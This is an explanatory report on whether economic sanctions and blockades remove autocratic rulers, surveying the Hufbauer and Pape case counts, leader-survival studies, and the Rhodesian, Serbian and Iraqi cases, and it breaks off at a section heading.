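# Sanctions and Blockades Against Rulers Who Need Little Cooperation From Citizens

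## What are sanctions meant to do to a ruler, and which rulers need little from citizens?

Economic sanctions are restrictions on trade, finance, travel or aid that one or more states impose to change another state's conduct or its government. Athens restricted trade with neighbouring Megara as early as 432 BC, shortly before the Peloponnesian War. Sanctions became a regular part of diplomacy after the First World War, when the founders of the League of Nations hoped that the threat of economic isolation would stop aggressors without a fight. *International Economic Sanctions* (Iacoviello, 2025) reports a database count of more than 500 active cases by 2023.

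### Sanctions, blockades and export controls

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007), a study of 174 cases between 1914 and 2000, defines sanctions as a government's deliberate "withdrawal, or threat of withdrawal, of customary trade or financial relations" for a foreign policy purpose. Scholars usually start from this definition. The state imposing the sanctions (the "sender") can refuse to sell to the target or buy from it, cut off loans, or freeze assets. Since the 1990s senders have also imposed travel bans on named officials and businessmen and frozen their bank accounts, partly because the broad embargo on Iraq had harmed ordinary Iraqis so much.

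A blockade is the use of armed force, usually naval, to stop goods from entering or leaving a country. The Charter of the United Nations distinguishes blockades from economic sanctions. Article 41 lists the interruption of economic relations among measures that involve no armed force, while Article 42 lists blockade among the operations of air, sea and land forces. Unless the Security Council has authorised it, a blockade is an act of war and starts an armed conflict, as Heintschel von Heinegg (2015) explains in *Blockade*. He adds that wartime contraband rules cover only goods bound for the enemy, so a blockade is the only lawful method of warfare for stopping an enemy's exports, which matters a good deal for oil exporters.

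Courts and civil authorities enforce sanctions, mostly against banks and firms within their reach, whereas navies enforce blockades and can turn back ships whose owners are outside the sender's jurisdiction. Broadberry and Harrison (2025), in *Do Economic Warfare and Sanctions Work?*, therefore class blockade with bombing and sabotage as economic warfare. But they also find that all these instruments aim to reduce either the target's earnings or its supplies. In the Napoleonic Wars, navies mostly tried to stop the enemy's exports so that it would run out of gold to pay for the war. By the two world wars, the main aim was to stop the enemy's imports.

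Export controls are narrower. They forbid the sale of particular goods to particular buyers or require a licence for it, and a government can loosen them by granting licences. In December 2025 President Trump announced that the American chip designer Nvidia could sell its second-best AI chip, the H200, to China, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). Export controls often come with no demand that the target could meet. Iacoviello sees little prospect that the restrictions on advanced chip-making technology for China will end, whatever China does. If so, the restrictions give China no reason to change its policy, because doing so would not get them lifted. They make sense if the aim is to keep the technology out of China's hands.

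### Changing a policy and removing a government

Hufbauer and colleagues sort their cases by what the sender wanted. Some senders wanted a modest change, such as the release of a few prisoners. Others wanted to halt a military adventure, weaken an enemy's armed forces or obtain some other large concession, such as the surrender of territory. The most common aim was regime change, which accounts for 80 of their 204 observations (a long case can yield more than one). Scholars still disagree about how many of those attempts worked.

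Sanctions meant to change a policy are not always easy to distinguish from sanctions meant to remove a government. American sanctions on Cuba began in the early 1960s over compensation for seized property. Their aim then shifted to destabilising the government, later to curbing Cuban military activity in Africa, and by the 1990s to securing democracy. A demand for free elections is formally a demand for a policy change, but for a president who would lose them it amounts to a demand to leave office, and Hufbauer and colleagues classify it as a demand for regime change.

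Sanctions that seek a concession give a ruler a different choice from sanctions that seek his removal. According to *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, sanctions succeed when defiance hurts the target more than compliance would. A ruler may decide that releasing a prisoner or giving way in a border dispute would hurt him less than the sanctions do. But if he gives up office, he may also lose his fortune and his physical safety, and no plausible loss of trade outweighs that. Hufbauer and colleagues give Saddam Hussein as an example of an autocrat with little incentive to comply. They conclude that sanctions can help in such cases only by changing incentives or capabilities inside the country so that somebody else can take power.

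### Three routes to a ruler's fall

The best-known way sanctions are meant to work is by turning the public against the ruler. Imports fall, prices rise, people lose their jobs, and enough of them blame the government to bring it down through protest, strikes or armed revolt. *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (Pape, 1997) lists popular pressure and popular revolt as the two indirect ways sanctions coerce. For either to succeed, people must blame their ruler rather than the foreigners who imposed the sanctions, they must manage to act together, and the police must fail to stop them.

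Sanctions are also meant to turn elites against the ruler. Ministers, businessmen and officers lose contracts, foreign accounts or payments from the ruler, and decide they would do better under someone else. Defection takes far fewer people than revolt, and some of them command troops. The political scientist Babak RezaeeDaryakenari, writing in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Paradox of Economic Sanctions Against Non-Democratic Regimes*, describes the standard expectation for autocracies as a mixture of both routes, in which citizens' grievances produce unrest while elite grievances erode support for the government.

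The remaining route is to deprive the security forces of supplies, which does not depend on anybody's grievances. Security forces need fuel, ammunition, radios, vehicles and spare parts, and a state that imports these things can lose them. Officers may then be unable to carry out the ruler's orders even though they are still willing to. This would not remove the ruler unless someone, such as a crowd, a rival or a rebel army, took advantage of the police's inability to respond.

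Sanctions meant to cause revolt or defection work by punishment, which causes hardship so that people or elites demand a change. Sanctions meant to immobilise the security forces work by denial, which takes away the material means to act, whatever anyone wants. The distinction comes from the study of military coercion. Pape would not call denial a sanction. He calls it economic warfare, which weakens an adversary's capacity to fight and does not try to coerce through economic pain. This report uses "sanctions" for both, as governments do, but his distinction is useful for measurement. He measures sanctions by the loss of national income and economic warfare by the change in military production. An embargo could shrink a country's economy by a tenth and leave every police car running, or ground the police helicopters and hardly affect national income.

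As a rough test to tell punishment from denial, if everyone in the target country stayed perfectly loyal, punishment would achieve nothing but denial would work just as well. Cutting a ruler's income is hard to classify because the lost money might have paid a colonel's bonus or bought imported ammunition. Broadberry and Harrison cover both uses when they write that sanctions may threaten a regime's survival by shrinking its resources for co-option and repression.

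Sanctions programmes often mix the two. The European Union's human rights sanctions on Iran include travel bans and asset freezes, which make life unpleasant for the people on the list (Council of the EU, *Sanctions against Iran*). They also ban the sale to Iran of equipment that could be used for internal repression, and the provision of services to monitor or intercept telecommunications. EU foreign ministers have extended the programme to 13 April 2027 (The Brussels Times, *EU extends Iran human rights sanctions to 2027 amid escalating abuses*).

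### Whom a ruler needs

Punishment has a chance of working because rulers ordinarily depend on other people. A government needs revenue, most of which comes from taxing what people earn, make and sell, so it needs people to work and officials to collect the taxes. It also needs clerks to pass on its decisions, and soldiers and police to use force when citizens refuse to obey. All of these people can withhold cooperation. Workers can strike, traders can hide their income, officials can deliberately lose paperwork, and conscripts can refuse to fire on a crowd that may include their relatives.

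Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002), in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, distinguish two groups. The selectorate is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader. In a mass democracy these are the voters, and in an autocracy they are the people whose military rank or party membership lets them hope to install or remove leaders. The winning coalition is the smaller set of people whose support the ruler must keep to stay in office.

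How a ruler spends money depends on the size of her coalition, the supporters she needs. Suppose she has $1,000, and spending it all on a public good would be worth $20 to each person in the country. If she needs ten supporters, she can pay each of them $100, and they will prefer the cash. If she needs a hundred, each gets only $10 and would rather have the public good. (The two are equal at fifty supporters.) Rulers with small coalitions therefore tend to give private rewards, such as state monopolies, access to scarce foreign currency and a share of the bribes. Such rewards are the core of cooptation, which means keeping possible opponents loyal with money, posts or policy concessions.

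The ten do not defect to a rival because the rival, once in power, can pick a new coalition from the whole selectorate. In the model, a defector's chance of a place in that coalition is W/S, the size of the winning coalition divided by the size of the selectorate.

Suppose, in the same example, that sanctions halve the pool to $500, so that each of the ten insiders now gets $50 a year. A challenger promises that the sanctions will end when the ruler goes, which would restore the full $100. With a selectorate of 1,000, each defector has one chance in a hundred of staying on the payroll, so the promise is worth about $1 a year on average. Staying with the ruler for $50 is much better unless the challenger can offer an enormous payment up front. With a selectorate of only 20, the chance is one half and the promise is worth $50 a year, so almost any upfront payment makes defecting the better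 deal. Lost income alone therefore does not make insiders defect, because they also need some assurance of their place afterwards.

*Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, an assessment of the theory for authoritarian politics, questions whether "selectorate" and "winning coalition" mean much in countries where no working institutions structure the transfer of power. It also counts measuring the size of these groups among the theory's problems. Nobody can look up how many people a given dictator must keep happy. The theory is still a good guide to whom pressure would have to reach.

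Political scientists commonly sort dictatorships by who those people are:

- In a personalist regime power rests with one person, who appoints and dismisses officers and party officials at will. Iraq under Saddam Hussein is the usual example.
- In a single-party regime, such as China's, the party controls careers and policy and can outlast any particular leader.
- In a military regime the officer corps governs as a body, as the Argentine junta did from 1976 to 1983.
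- In a monarchy the royal family holds the main posts and settles the succession, as in Saudi Arabia.

Many governments are mixtures, and some move from one type to another as a leader pushes his colleagues aside.

### Rulers who need few people

Some rulers have found ways to need less from their citizens, and others may find new ways. A low-cooperation regime is a government that can fund itself and enforce its orders with little work, tax or consent from its citizens. A ruler may be able to do one but not the other.

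Today, rulers' independence from their citizens is mostly financial. A government that sells oil, receives foreign aid or has an outside patron (a foreign state that supplies it and so weakens the sanctions) can meet its bills without taxing its people much. In Hufbauer and colleagues' account, Saddam Hussein spent his oil money on police and palaces to maintain his regime. Cuba relied on Soviet support for decades. But foreign money does not end a ruler's need for people, since somebody must still pump the oil and guard the palace. In Iran, a strike by oil workers in the autumn of 1978 cut off the Shah's exports in the months before he fled.

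The other form, automated coercion, would solve the problem of enforcement. Machines would carry out most of the surveillance, policing and use of force, with few human officers. This is a projection, since no state runs this way. Police in many countries already use cameras and software to find people, but a human officer still makes the arrest and can refuse to. If machines also made arrests, the winning coalition might shrink to the handful of people who control and maintain them. The ruler would still need a source of money, so the two forms could well occur together.

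A ruler who relies on machines instead of people may be less exposed to some of the pressure that sanctions create. Hardship among citizens matters less to a government that needs neither their taxes nor their labour, and officers who have been replaced by machines cannot defect. But the machines would need chips, energy and spare parts, much of it probably from abroad, and they could not keep working through shortages as people can. An unpaid policeman may keep turning up for months out of fear, conviction or hope of back pay, while a data centre without electricity shuts down the same day. It is therefore an open question whether needing fewer people makes a ruler safer from economic pressure or only dependent on different things.

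## How often have sanctions removed a ruler?

The best-known estimate comes from Hufbauer and colleagues, who judge 25 of the 80 attempts at regime change in their study successful, or 31%. Sanctions brought down considerably fewer than 25 rulers, because in many of these cases the sender or someone else also used soldiers or backed a coup, and in some the ruler stayed in power.

### How the count works

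Hufbauer and colleagues rate every observation from 1 to 4 on two measures. The first is how far the sender got what it wanted. The second is how much the sanctions contributed to that result: 1 means they made matters worse, 2 that they contributed little or nothing, 3 that they contributed substantially and 4 that they were decisive. An observation counts as a success if the two ratings multiply to 9 or more, which requires at least a 3 on each.

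Haiti in the early 1990s gets a 4 for the result, because the military ruler Raoul Cédras left power. But it gets only a 1 for the contribution of sanctions, which drove desperate migrants towards the United States, and its overall score of 4 counts as a failure. Panama under Manuel Noriega scores 8 and also counts as a failure, since American troops removed him after sanctions had not. The marks are judgements, as Hufbauer and colleagues acknowledge, and rely heavily on earlier scholars' conclusions about each case.

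| What the sender wanted | Observations | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest policy change | 43 | 22 | 51% |
| Regime change or democratisation | 80 | 25 | 31% |
| End to a minor military adventure | 19 | 4 | 21% |
| Weaker armed forces | 29 | 9 | 31% |
| Other major policy change | 33 | 10 | 30% |
| All aims | 204 | 70 | 34% |

The success rate for regime change was higher in the 1990 edition of the study, at 52%, or 11 of 21 attempts to destabilise a government. The third edition widened the category to include pressure for elections and added cases from the 1990s. Only 9 of the 30 attempts after the Cold War succeeded. Hufbauer extended the count to 2014 in *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed*, which brought it to 29 successes in 90 attempts and left the rate at 32%.

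Economic damage seems to help sanctions remove a ruler, though not reliably. Targets in the successful regime-change cases lost 3.4% of national income on average, compared with 2.3% in the failures. Both averages exclude Iraq, whose losses after 1990 were so large that they would outweigh the other cases. Saddam Hussein stayed in power through twelve years of those losses, until the United States invaded.

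Rulers who do not answer to voters have withstood sanctions more often than the average target. In the case tables of Hufbauer and colleagues, senders succeeded in 9 of 40 attempts against autocracies and in 7 of 9 against democracies. Most of the remaining attempts were against governments somewhere in between. The nine successes against autocracies, with the year each episode began, were in the Dominican Republic (1960), Uganda (1972), Nicaragua (1977), Libya (1978), Poland (1981), Lesotho (1982), Malawi (1992), Niger (1996) and Serbia (1998).

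Libya is an odd case on that list because Muammar Gaddafi ruled until a rebellion in 2011. He did surrender the suspects in the bombing of Pan Am flight 103 and give up his weapons programmes, and Hufbauer and colleagues give that result their highest score. Poland's General Jaruzelski was also still in office when the sanctions episode there ended in 1987. Among the democracies, one of the successes kept a president in place. According to Hufbauer, the threat of sanctions alone reversed a coup in Paraguay in 1996. These cases can reasonably be called foreign policy successes, but the ruler did not fall in any of them.

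### Pape's recount

Pape re-examined the 40 successes claimed in the 1990 edition and accepted five. He credits sanctions only if the target conceded a significant part of the sender's demands after the sender threatened or imposed sanctions, and if no other explanation is more credible. Of the other 35 cases, he concluded that force settled 18, the target never made the concession in 8, 6 were ordinary trade disputes, and the evidence was inconclusive in 3.

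Attempts to bring down governments fared especially badly. Pape puts nine of the eleven claimed successes down to force, all except Finland in 1958 and Lesotho in 1982:

- Coups sponsored by the United States, in one case together with Britain, overthrew governments in Iran, Laos, Brazil, South Vietnam and Chile.
- A Tanzanian invasion defeated Idi Amin in Uganda, and Sandinista guerrillas defeated Anastasio Somoza in Nicaragua.
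- In the Dominican Republic the followers of the dictator Rafael Trujillo fled from the threat of an American invasion.
- Rhodesia's white minority government gave way to a guerrilla war.

Pape argues that the coup plotters did not need sanctions to show them that Washington would welcome a change, because American officials told them so directly. In South Vietnam, officials assured the generals that the United States would not oppose a coup and would recognise the new government, and kept asking for details of the plan to judge whether it would work. In Rhodesia, sanctions had little effect on the economy in their first ten years. Rhodesia's position collapsed after the mid-1970s, when the guerrillas gained bases in Mozambique and more weapons from the Soviet Union and China.

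Kimberly Ann Elliott, one of the scholars whose count Pape criticised, co-wrote the third edition ten years later, and it still scores all eleven cases as successes. The two sides largely agree on what happened, since Hufbauer and colleagues list covert action alongside sanctions in all five coup cases. They argue that governments nearly always combine sanctions with other weapons, so it makes sense to measure how much the sanctions added. Pape asks whether sanctions can replace force. On that narrower question, the two sides are closer than their counts make them appear, because Hufbauer and colleagues also warn presidents not to rely on sanctions alone.

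Pape's test is probably too strict in some cases. A cut in foreign credit could have damaged Chile's economy enough to bring hesitant officers into the plot against Salvador Allende, but under his rules that contribution would not count. The test does suit a sender that has no army at the border and no friends in the officer corps, and for such a sender the 31% is much too high. Pape also attributes the 1982 Suriname case, which the third edition counts as regime change, to guerrillas. Removing it along with the nine cases leaves 15 successes in 80 attempts, or 19%. Pape's recount stopped with the 1990 edition, so his test might also remove some of the later successes.

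The same exclusions reduce the count for autocracies even more. The Dominican Republic, Uganda and Nicaragua drop out because force was used, and Libya and Poland because the ruler stayed in power. That leaves at most four cases in 40: Lesotho, Malawi, Niger and Serbia. Even these cases are mixed. South Africa also made military threats against Lesotho, Niger's president was killed by his own guards, and Slobodan Milošević lost power a year after NATO bombed Serbia.

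### What a change in yearly risk means

Neither count has a comparison group. Rulers lose office for many reasons, and sanctions often last for years, so some rulers will fall while under sanctions even if the sanctions have no effect. The failed attempts at regime change lasted eight years on average. If rulers had a 10% chance of losing office each year without foreign pressure, 57% would be gone after eight years.

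Later researchers have therefore estimated a hazard, which is the chance that a leader who is in office at the start of a year will have lost it by the end. They then ask whether the hazard is higher under sanctions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that sanctions raise it from 10% to 13%. The share of leaders still in office would fall like this:

| After | 10% yearly risk | 13% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
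| 1 year | 90% | 87% |
| 2 years | 81% | 76% |
| 3 years | 73% | 66% |
| 4 years | 66% | 57% |
| 5 years | 59% | 50% |

Each figure is the previous one multiplied by 0.90 without sanctions or 0.87 with them. Over five years, about 50 leaders in every 100 lose office with sanctions, compared with 41 without them. Sanctions account for nine of the 50, but nobody could tell which nine. A researcher could accurately describe the same effect as a 30% increase in the annual risk of losing office, which sounds larger.

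The same 30% increase in risk matters less to a secure ruler. If his yearly risk of losing power was 2%, it rises to 2.6%, and his chance of lasting five years falls from 90% to 88%. Many of the autocrats whom senders most want to remove are in roughly this position, so an estimate averaged over all leaders could easily overstate the effect of sanctions on them.

Marinov (2005), in *Do Economic Sanctions Destabilize Country Leaders?*, used records covering many countries over many years to test whether economic pressure destabilises targeted leaders, and found that it does. He argued that leaders give in to a foreign demand only if holding out endangers their own position, so sanctions that never threatened anyone's hold on office could not change policy. He concluded that sanctions may be better at changing policies than pessimists think, but warned that they do real harm to the people caught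 in the middle.

### Why Licht found a smaller effect

Ten years later, Licht (2015) concluded in *Hazards or Hassles* that "sanctions rarely destabilize their targets." She found a considerably smaller effect than earlier work had suggested, and attributed the difference to the data and the choice of statistical model.

According to Karabulut's *The Impact of Democratic Sanctions on Leaders*, Marinov used a fixed-effects model, which mainly compares a country's years under sanctions with its own years without them. This accounts for permanent differences between countries. If one country has a coup every few years and another has none, the model does not attribute that difference to sanctions. It does not account for things that change within a country from year to year, so the researcher has to measure those and include them separately.

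Comparing a ruler's years under sanctions with his other years can overstate the effect of sanctions. Suppose a president governs quietly for ten years. Then the currency collapses, crowds fill the capital, his police shoot some of the demonstrators, and foreign governments respond with sanctions. He falls within the year. His risk of losing office was far higher that year than in the quiet years, and researchers whose model has no good measure of the crisis will attribute his fall to the sanctions, though he might have fallen just as fast without them. A fairer comparison would be with other presidents who faced the same kind of crisis but were not sanctioned.

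Licht tries to make that fairer comparison. Her model allows for the possibility that leaders who face threats or sanctions were already at a different level of risk from other leaders, and her estimates adjust for the difference. This adjustment can matter a lot. In the invented example above, sanctioned leaders lose office at 13% a year and others at 10%. If the sanctioned leaders' risk would have been 12% without sanctions, then sanctions add one percentage point a year, not three. Over five years, they would bring down three extra leaders in every 100 instead of nine.

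She also used better data on how leaders lose office. A dataset obscures how often leaders are forced out if it counts a president who steps down at the end of his last permitted term the same way as one removed by a coup or an election defeat.

Some independent evidence suggests that senders do target insecure leaders. According to Karabulut, Spaniel and Smith (2015) found that foreign powers are less likely to sanction a leader the longer he has been in office. New leaders have usually had less time to buy support and remove rivals. But some targets, such as the Kims in North Korea, are among the most entrenched rulers anywhere, and cases like theirs would make sanctions look less effective than they are. Licht's result suggests that, on balance, earlier estimates were too high.

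Adjusting for a leader's risk just before sanctions begin could remove part of their effect, because the prospect of sanctions may already have raised that risk by scaring off lenders or emboldening plotters. Licht takes account of leaders under threat of sanctions as well as those under sanctions, which should limit the problem. Her estimate still seems the better guide of the two, since a sender deciding whether to act needs to know what would happen to this particular ruler if it did nothing.

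### The threats that never became sanctions

Selection can also make sanctions look less effective than they are. Davis (2019), in *Targeted Sanctions and Redistribution*, notes that we usually observe sanctions only when the target has decided it can live with them. Governments that could not withstand sanctions tend to give way beforehand, so the sanctions in force are mostly the hard cases. Hufbauer points out that in the 1970s South Korea and Taiwan both backed away from nuclear weapons work after the United States merely threatened sanctions.

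His dataset includes recorded threats of this kind, and an episode begins with the first recorded threat even if it was private at the time. But a private warning that works at once may leave no record, so the 34% success rate for all aims could well be too low.

This matters much less for the removal of rulers. A government can quietly drop a reactor project and deny that it ever had one, but historians would be unlikely to miss a ruler's resignation under a foreign threat. As the previous section explained, a ruler would also have far more to lose by resigning than by changing a policy. The hidden successes are therefore likely to be mostly policy changes. If anything, counting them would widen the gap between how often sanctions win concessions and how often they remove a ruler.

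### A leader can fall while the regime survives

Marinov and Licht both study leaders rather than regimes. A regime is the wider arrangement that decides who may rule and by what means, such as a ruling party, a royal family or a junta, and it can outlive any number of leaders. Cuba changed leaders without changing its regime when Fidel Castro formally gave up the presidency in 2008 and his brother Raúl took it over. South Africa's regime ended without anyone overthrowing its leader. F. W. de Klerk accepted elections that he expected to lose, and white minority rule ended in 1994.

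When a regime falls, its leader nearly always falls too, but leaders often lose power while the regime survives. If sanctions rarely remove leaders, they must end regimes even more rarely. Even the modest effect Licht found is therefore somewhat optimistic for a sender that wants a different kind of government.

Archigos, the dataset of leaders that most of this research uses, separates departures under a country's normal rules from irregular ones, such as coups and revolts, and from removal by a foreign state or death. Karabulut used it to study irregular departures among leaders of 60 countries between 1990 and 2015. The study compared the effects of sanctions that demand democracy, for instance new elections or the return of an elected president, with those of sanctions over weapons, terrorism or drugs. Leaders facing demands for democracy were more likely to lose power irregularly. Faster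 economic growth made such a fall less likely whatever the sanctions were for, which fits the idea that hardship weakens a ruler.

This finding does not answer Licht, though it appears to support Marinov. Karabulut's main analysis covers only countries under sanctions, so it compares one kind of sanction with another and cannot show what would have happened without sanctions. Western governments also tend to demand elections just after a coup or a stolen vote, when a ruler is least secure. One would expect a high rate of irregular exits at such times even if the sanctions had no effect.

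### Newer data and the case of aid

In *Sanctions Effectiveness, Development and Regime Type*, Portela and Mora-Sanguinetti (2023) point out that much of the research on sanctions and autocracy still uses either the Hufbauer data, which stop in 2000, or the Threat and Imposition of Sanctions dataset (TIES), which stops in 2005. They built a dataset of 309 episodes from 1990 to 2018. It counts suspended foreign aid as a separate type of sanction, while other datasets tend to omit it or combine it with other measures.

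They measure whether the target complied with the sender's demands. Their results therefore don't change Licht's estimate of how often leaders fall, but they help show which governments give way. Democracies were more vulnerable than autocracies, and the freer the country, the more vulnerable it was. Among autocracies, single-party regimes and monarchies resisted best, while personalist regimes had more trouble resisting. These results, from a separate and more recent set of cases, agree with the Hufbauer data, in which attempts at regime change were least successful against autocracies.

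Portela and Mora-Sanguinetti found that richer autocracies resisted sanctions in general better than poor ones, but that wealth gave no protection against aid suspensions. They attribute this to how easily a government can replace what it has lost. A state that can no longer sell to Europe may find other buyers or a smuggling route, and a richer state has more means of doing so, but few donors are available to replace one that has left.

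Malawi, one of the four autocracies remaining from the Hufbauer count, fits this explanation well. Western donors suspended aid in 1992. A year later President Hastings Banda held a referendum on whether to keep the one-party system, and voters rejected it. He lost a competitive election in 1994. Hufbauer and colleagues give the episode 16 out of 16, their only perfect score for pressure on an autocracy to change its regime. The donors needed no troops, and they withheld money that Banda could not easily get elsewhere.

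## Why does economic pressure so rarely reach the ruler?

Most sanctions act less directly than the suspension of aid to Malawi. They reduce a country's income, but the ruler still controls the budget, the customs posts and the police, so he can largely decide who bears the loss. He can also profit from the shortages, blame foreigners, let his critics emigrate and arrest those who stay. Scholars have good evidence for some of these responses but mostly anecdotes for others.

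### Who bears the loss

An autocrat can protect his supporters from sanctions more easily than an elected leader can because he has fewer supporters to protect. Suppose a country earns $100 million a year, the ruler's supporters receive $10 million of it, and sanctions cost the country $10 million. If the ruler protects his supporters completely, everyone else's income falls from $90 million to $80 million, or by 11%. They would have lost 10% even if the whole country had shared the loss equally, so protecting the supporters costs them little extra. If the supporters had received half of the national income, protecting them would have cost everyone else 20% of their income.

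*A Hand upon the Throat of the Nation* (Wood 2008) describes how Rhodesia's government increasingly shifted the losses from sanctions away from its main supporters and onto black Rhodesians, who were already much poorer. The white minority government, led by Ian Smith, had declared independence from Britain in November 1965 to avoid majority rule, and UN sanctions stayed in force until the end of 1979. Shifting the losses protected the government from discontent among its supporters but made it more enemies. As the economy deteriorated, poor and unemployed black Rhodesians increasingly joined the guerrillas, whose war did more than sanctions to end white rule.

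A ruler can also run out of people to take from. He may then stop paying some insiders so that more money is left for the others, and use violence to keep the rest obedient. Wood cites Saddam Hussein's execution of dozens of senior Republican Guard officers in 2000. The Guard existed to protect the regime, so the executions suggest that Saddam feared defection even there, though it is hard to know how much sanctions contributed.

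### Profits from scarcity

Sanctions make banned goods scarce, so anyone who can still bring them in can charge more. If a litre of petrol costs $1 across the border and $3 in the capital, whoever controls the crossing can keep most of the $2 difference. A ruler can take that money himself or let favoured officers and businessmen earn it.

According to Wood, the Rhodesian government increasingly made access to such profits depend on loyalty and harassed white moderates who challenged Smith's policies. Slobodan Milošević also rewarded supporters in Yugoslavia with such profits. Wallensteen's *A Century of Economic Sanctions* (2000) describes smuggling networks that spread from Yugoslavia through neighbouring countries and argues that they helped strengthen the regime.

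Higher margins do not always bring a ruler more money, because fewer goods get through. A government that taxed 100 million litres of petrol at 10 cents a litre collected $10 million. At a profit of $2 a litre, its smugglers would have to bring in 5 million litres to match that, and 2 million litres would earn them only $4 million. Opposition groups often smuggle too, as Wood points out, and can spend the proceeds on fighting the government. Scarcity probably helps a ruler most when he firmly controls the ports and border posts.

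### Blaming the foreigner

In 1965 the British prime minister, Harold Wilson, expected Rhodesia to capitulate within weeks. The Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung visited two months after Rhodesia declared independence and found little sign of capitulation. He relied on his own observations, documents, and informal interviews with Rhodesians, mostly businessmen, and with politicians from other African countries.

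Galtung's *On the Effects of International Economic Sanctions* (1967) challenged the assumption that a society under economic pressure will split. He argued that hardship can unite people, at least at first, if they see the pressure as an attack on their whole society, feel little sympathy for the attackers and still believe in their own cause. White Rhodesians largely met these conditions. Shops in Salisbury, the capital, put up posters of determined men in uniform tightening their belts, and many people seemed to enjoy the feeling of serving their country again.

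Sanctions also changed who had influence among the whites. Observers told Galtung that Smith's white opponents numbered about 20,000 and were mainly bankers, industrialists, lawyers, teachers and journalists, although he knew of no solid data on this. These people lost prestige to the farmers, who were keeping the population fed and tended to support the government. Smith's opponents also had no good way to learn how many others agreed with them. Even a majority might have stayed quiet because each person thought he was in a minority.

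Galtung's evidence comes from the first months of fourteen years of sanctions on Rhodesia, and he described unity among a privileged minority. Black Rhodesians did not rally to Smith. But in *Economic sanctions* (2006), Galtung recounts seeing something similar in Yugoslavia in 1993, where the democratic opposition disliked Milošević but agreed with him that the UN sanctions were unjust. Schneider reassessed the Rhodesia article in the *Journal of Global Security Studies* in 2026. He compared the effectiveness of sanctions from 1949 to 2023 and concluded that Galtung's pessimism may partly reflect how seldom sanctions worked during the Cold War.

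*Claims to legitimacy count* (Grauvogel and Von Soest, 2014) uses a dataset of sanctions between 1990 and 2011 to study when sanctions rally support for a ruler. It applies fuzzy-set comparison, which scores each case from 0 to 1 on several conditions and identifies combinations that regularly go with the same outcome. Sanctions strengthened authoritarian rule when the regime could make resistance to them part of its claim to deserve power. This happened in regimes that already had a strong claim to legitimacy and had few economic and social ties to the countries imposing the sanctions. A revolutionary party that has always warned of foreign enemies, for example, can present an embargo as proof that it was right more easily than an officer who seized power last year.

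A ruler cannot easily rally the whole country while protecting his insiders. Wood argues that people are more likely to rally when everyone suffers alike and become resentful when they see the ruler's friends living well. He therefore expects rallies behind autocrats to be rare or short. In Serbia, Milošević's popularity rose after sanctions began, but years of war and economic decline later helped the opposition remove him.

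The type of sanction may matter too. In a survey experiment in Venezuela, moderates and opposition supporters were more likely to back sanctions on named individuals than conventional sanctions (Sejersen 2019, *Severing the lifelines of tyranny*). Sanctions on individuals, such as freezing a bank account in Miami, are harder for a president to describe as an attack on the nation.

### Critics who leave

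The people who would lead a protest may emigrate instead. In Wallensteen's account, sanctions most hurt the white Rhodesians who traded with Britain and felt most loyal to it. These liberals soon had to leave the country or find other work, and that work often helped Rhodesia withstand the sanctions. Prime Minister Ian Smith's critics were also the people who could leave most easily. Galtung noticed that a lawyer or teacher could start again abroad, whereas farmers usually passed their land on to their children and so had a reason to stay.

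This is a plausible interpretation of one case, but neither scholar measured how much emigration reduced opposition. Emigration can also hurt a government that needs the people who leave. In the late 1970s, white emigration left Rhodesia short of skilled workers and of conscripts for the war. A ruler who needed neither those workers nor those conscripts might welcome his critics' departure.

### Protest and the police response

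The evidence on repression is better than the evidence on rallies or emigration. Wood studied 157 countries from 1976 to 2001, measuring repression on a five-point scale that covered political killings, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment. He graded American and UN sanctions as mild, moderate or comprehensive, and tested whether repression was worse the following year. He controlled for earlier repression, civil war, protests, democracy, population and the state of the economy.

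The table gives his estimates for a state that is at the second-worst level of the scale and is neither a democracy nor in a civil war. "Worse" is the chance that it moves to the worst level within a year, and "better" is the chance that it improves by one level.

| Severity of sanctions | US: worse | US: better | UN: worse | UN: better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 53% | 5% | 53% |
| Mild | 7% | 47% | 9% | 43% |
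| Moderate | 10% | 41% | 16% | 33% |
| Comprehensive | 14% | 35% | 25% | 24% |

Comprehensive UN sanctions multiply a state's risk of reaching the worst level of repression within the year by five, to one in four, and more than halve its chance of improvement. These estimates rest on very few cases, chiefly Rhodesia, Yugoslavia and Iraq. Wood, using a different measure of repression, found that UN sanctions were no worse than American ones.

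Wood also acknowledges that senders often choose governments that have already begun to crack down, so some of the later violence might have happened without sanctions. Licht makes a similar criticism of earlier work on how long leaders survive. In a model that allows for this problem, Wood found that sanctions were still associated with more repression, but he says the problem needs more work, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

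Mild UN sanctions are mostly arms embargoes, which take equipment away from the security forces but leave the ruler with money to pay his supporters. When Wood examined these sanctions separately, he found no reliable link with repression, so they do not seem to provoke a crackdown or prevent one. (The 9% in the table comes from a model that assumes each step in severity adds a similar amount.)

In a second analysis, however, Wood found more protests, riots and strikes in the year after the United States or the UN imposed sanctions, with a larger increase after UN sanctions. Economic losses are part of the explanation. He estimated that each step in severity reduced national income by about 0.4% for American sanctions and 2.3% for UN sanctions. Sanctions can also encourage the opposition by showing that it has support abroad, as they did for the African National Congress in South Africa and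 Solidarity in Poland. A threat of sanctions could have the same effect before anyone had lost money. But according to Wood, research found that American threats against China after the Tiananmen Square massacre did not improve human rights and may have made matters worse.

Sanctions therefore seem better at starting protests than at stopping the police from ending them. Peksen (2022) reviewed the research and concluded that most targeted regimes respond to growing dissent with more violence and repression. Gutmann, Langer and Neuenkirch (2026), in *International Sanctions and Constitutional Compliance*, found a similar division in data on 182 countries from 1962 to 2022. Under sanctions, democratic governments followed their constitutions more closely, while autocratic governments, which needed less broad support, violated theirs more.

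Unrest can also become civil war without removing the ruler. The University of Marburg's *New publication on sanctions, corruption, and domestic conflict* (2026) describes a study of 122 countries between 1996 and 2020 by Mohammad Reza Farzanegan and Mohamad Alkurdi Albarawi. They found that trade sanctions were associated with more deaths in internal conflict where political corruption was already high.

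### Two models of a dictator under sanctions

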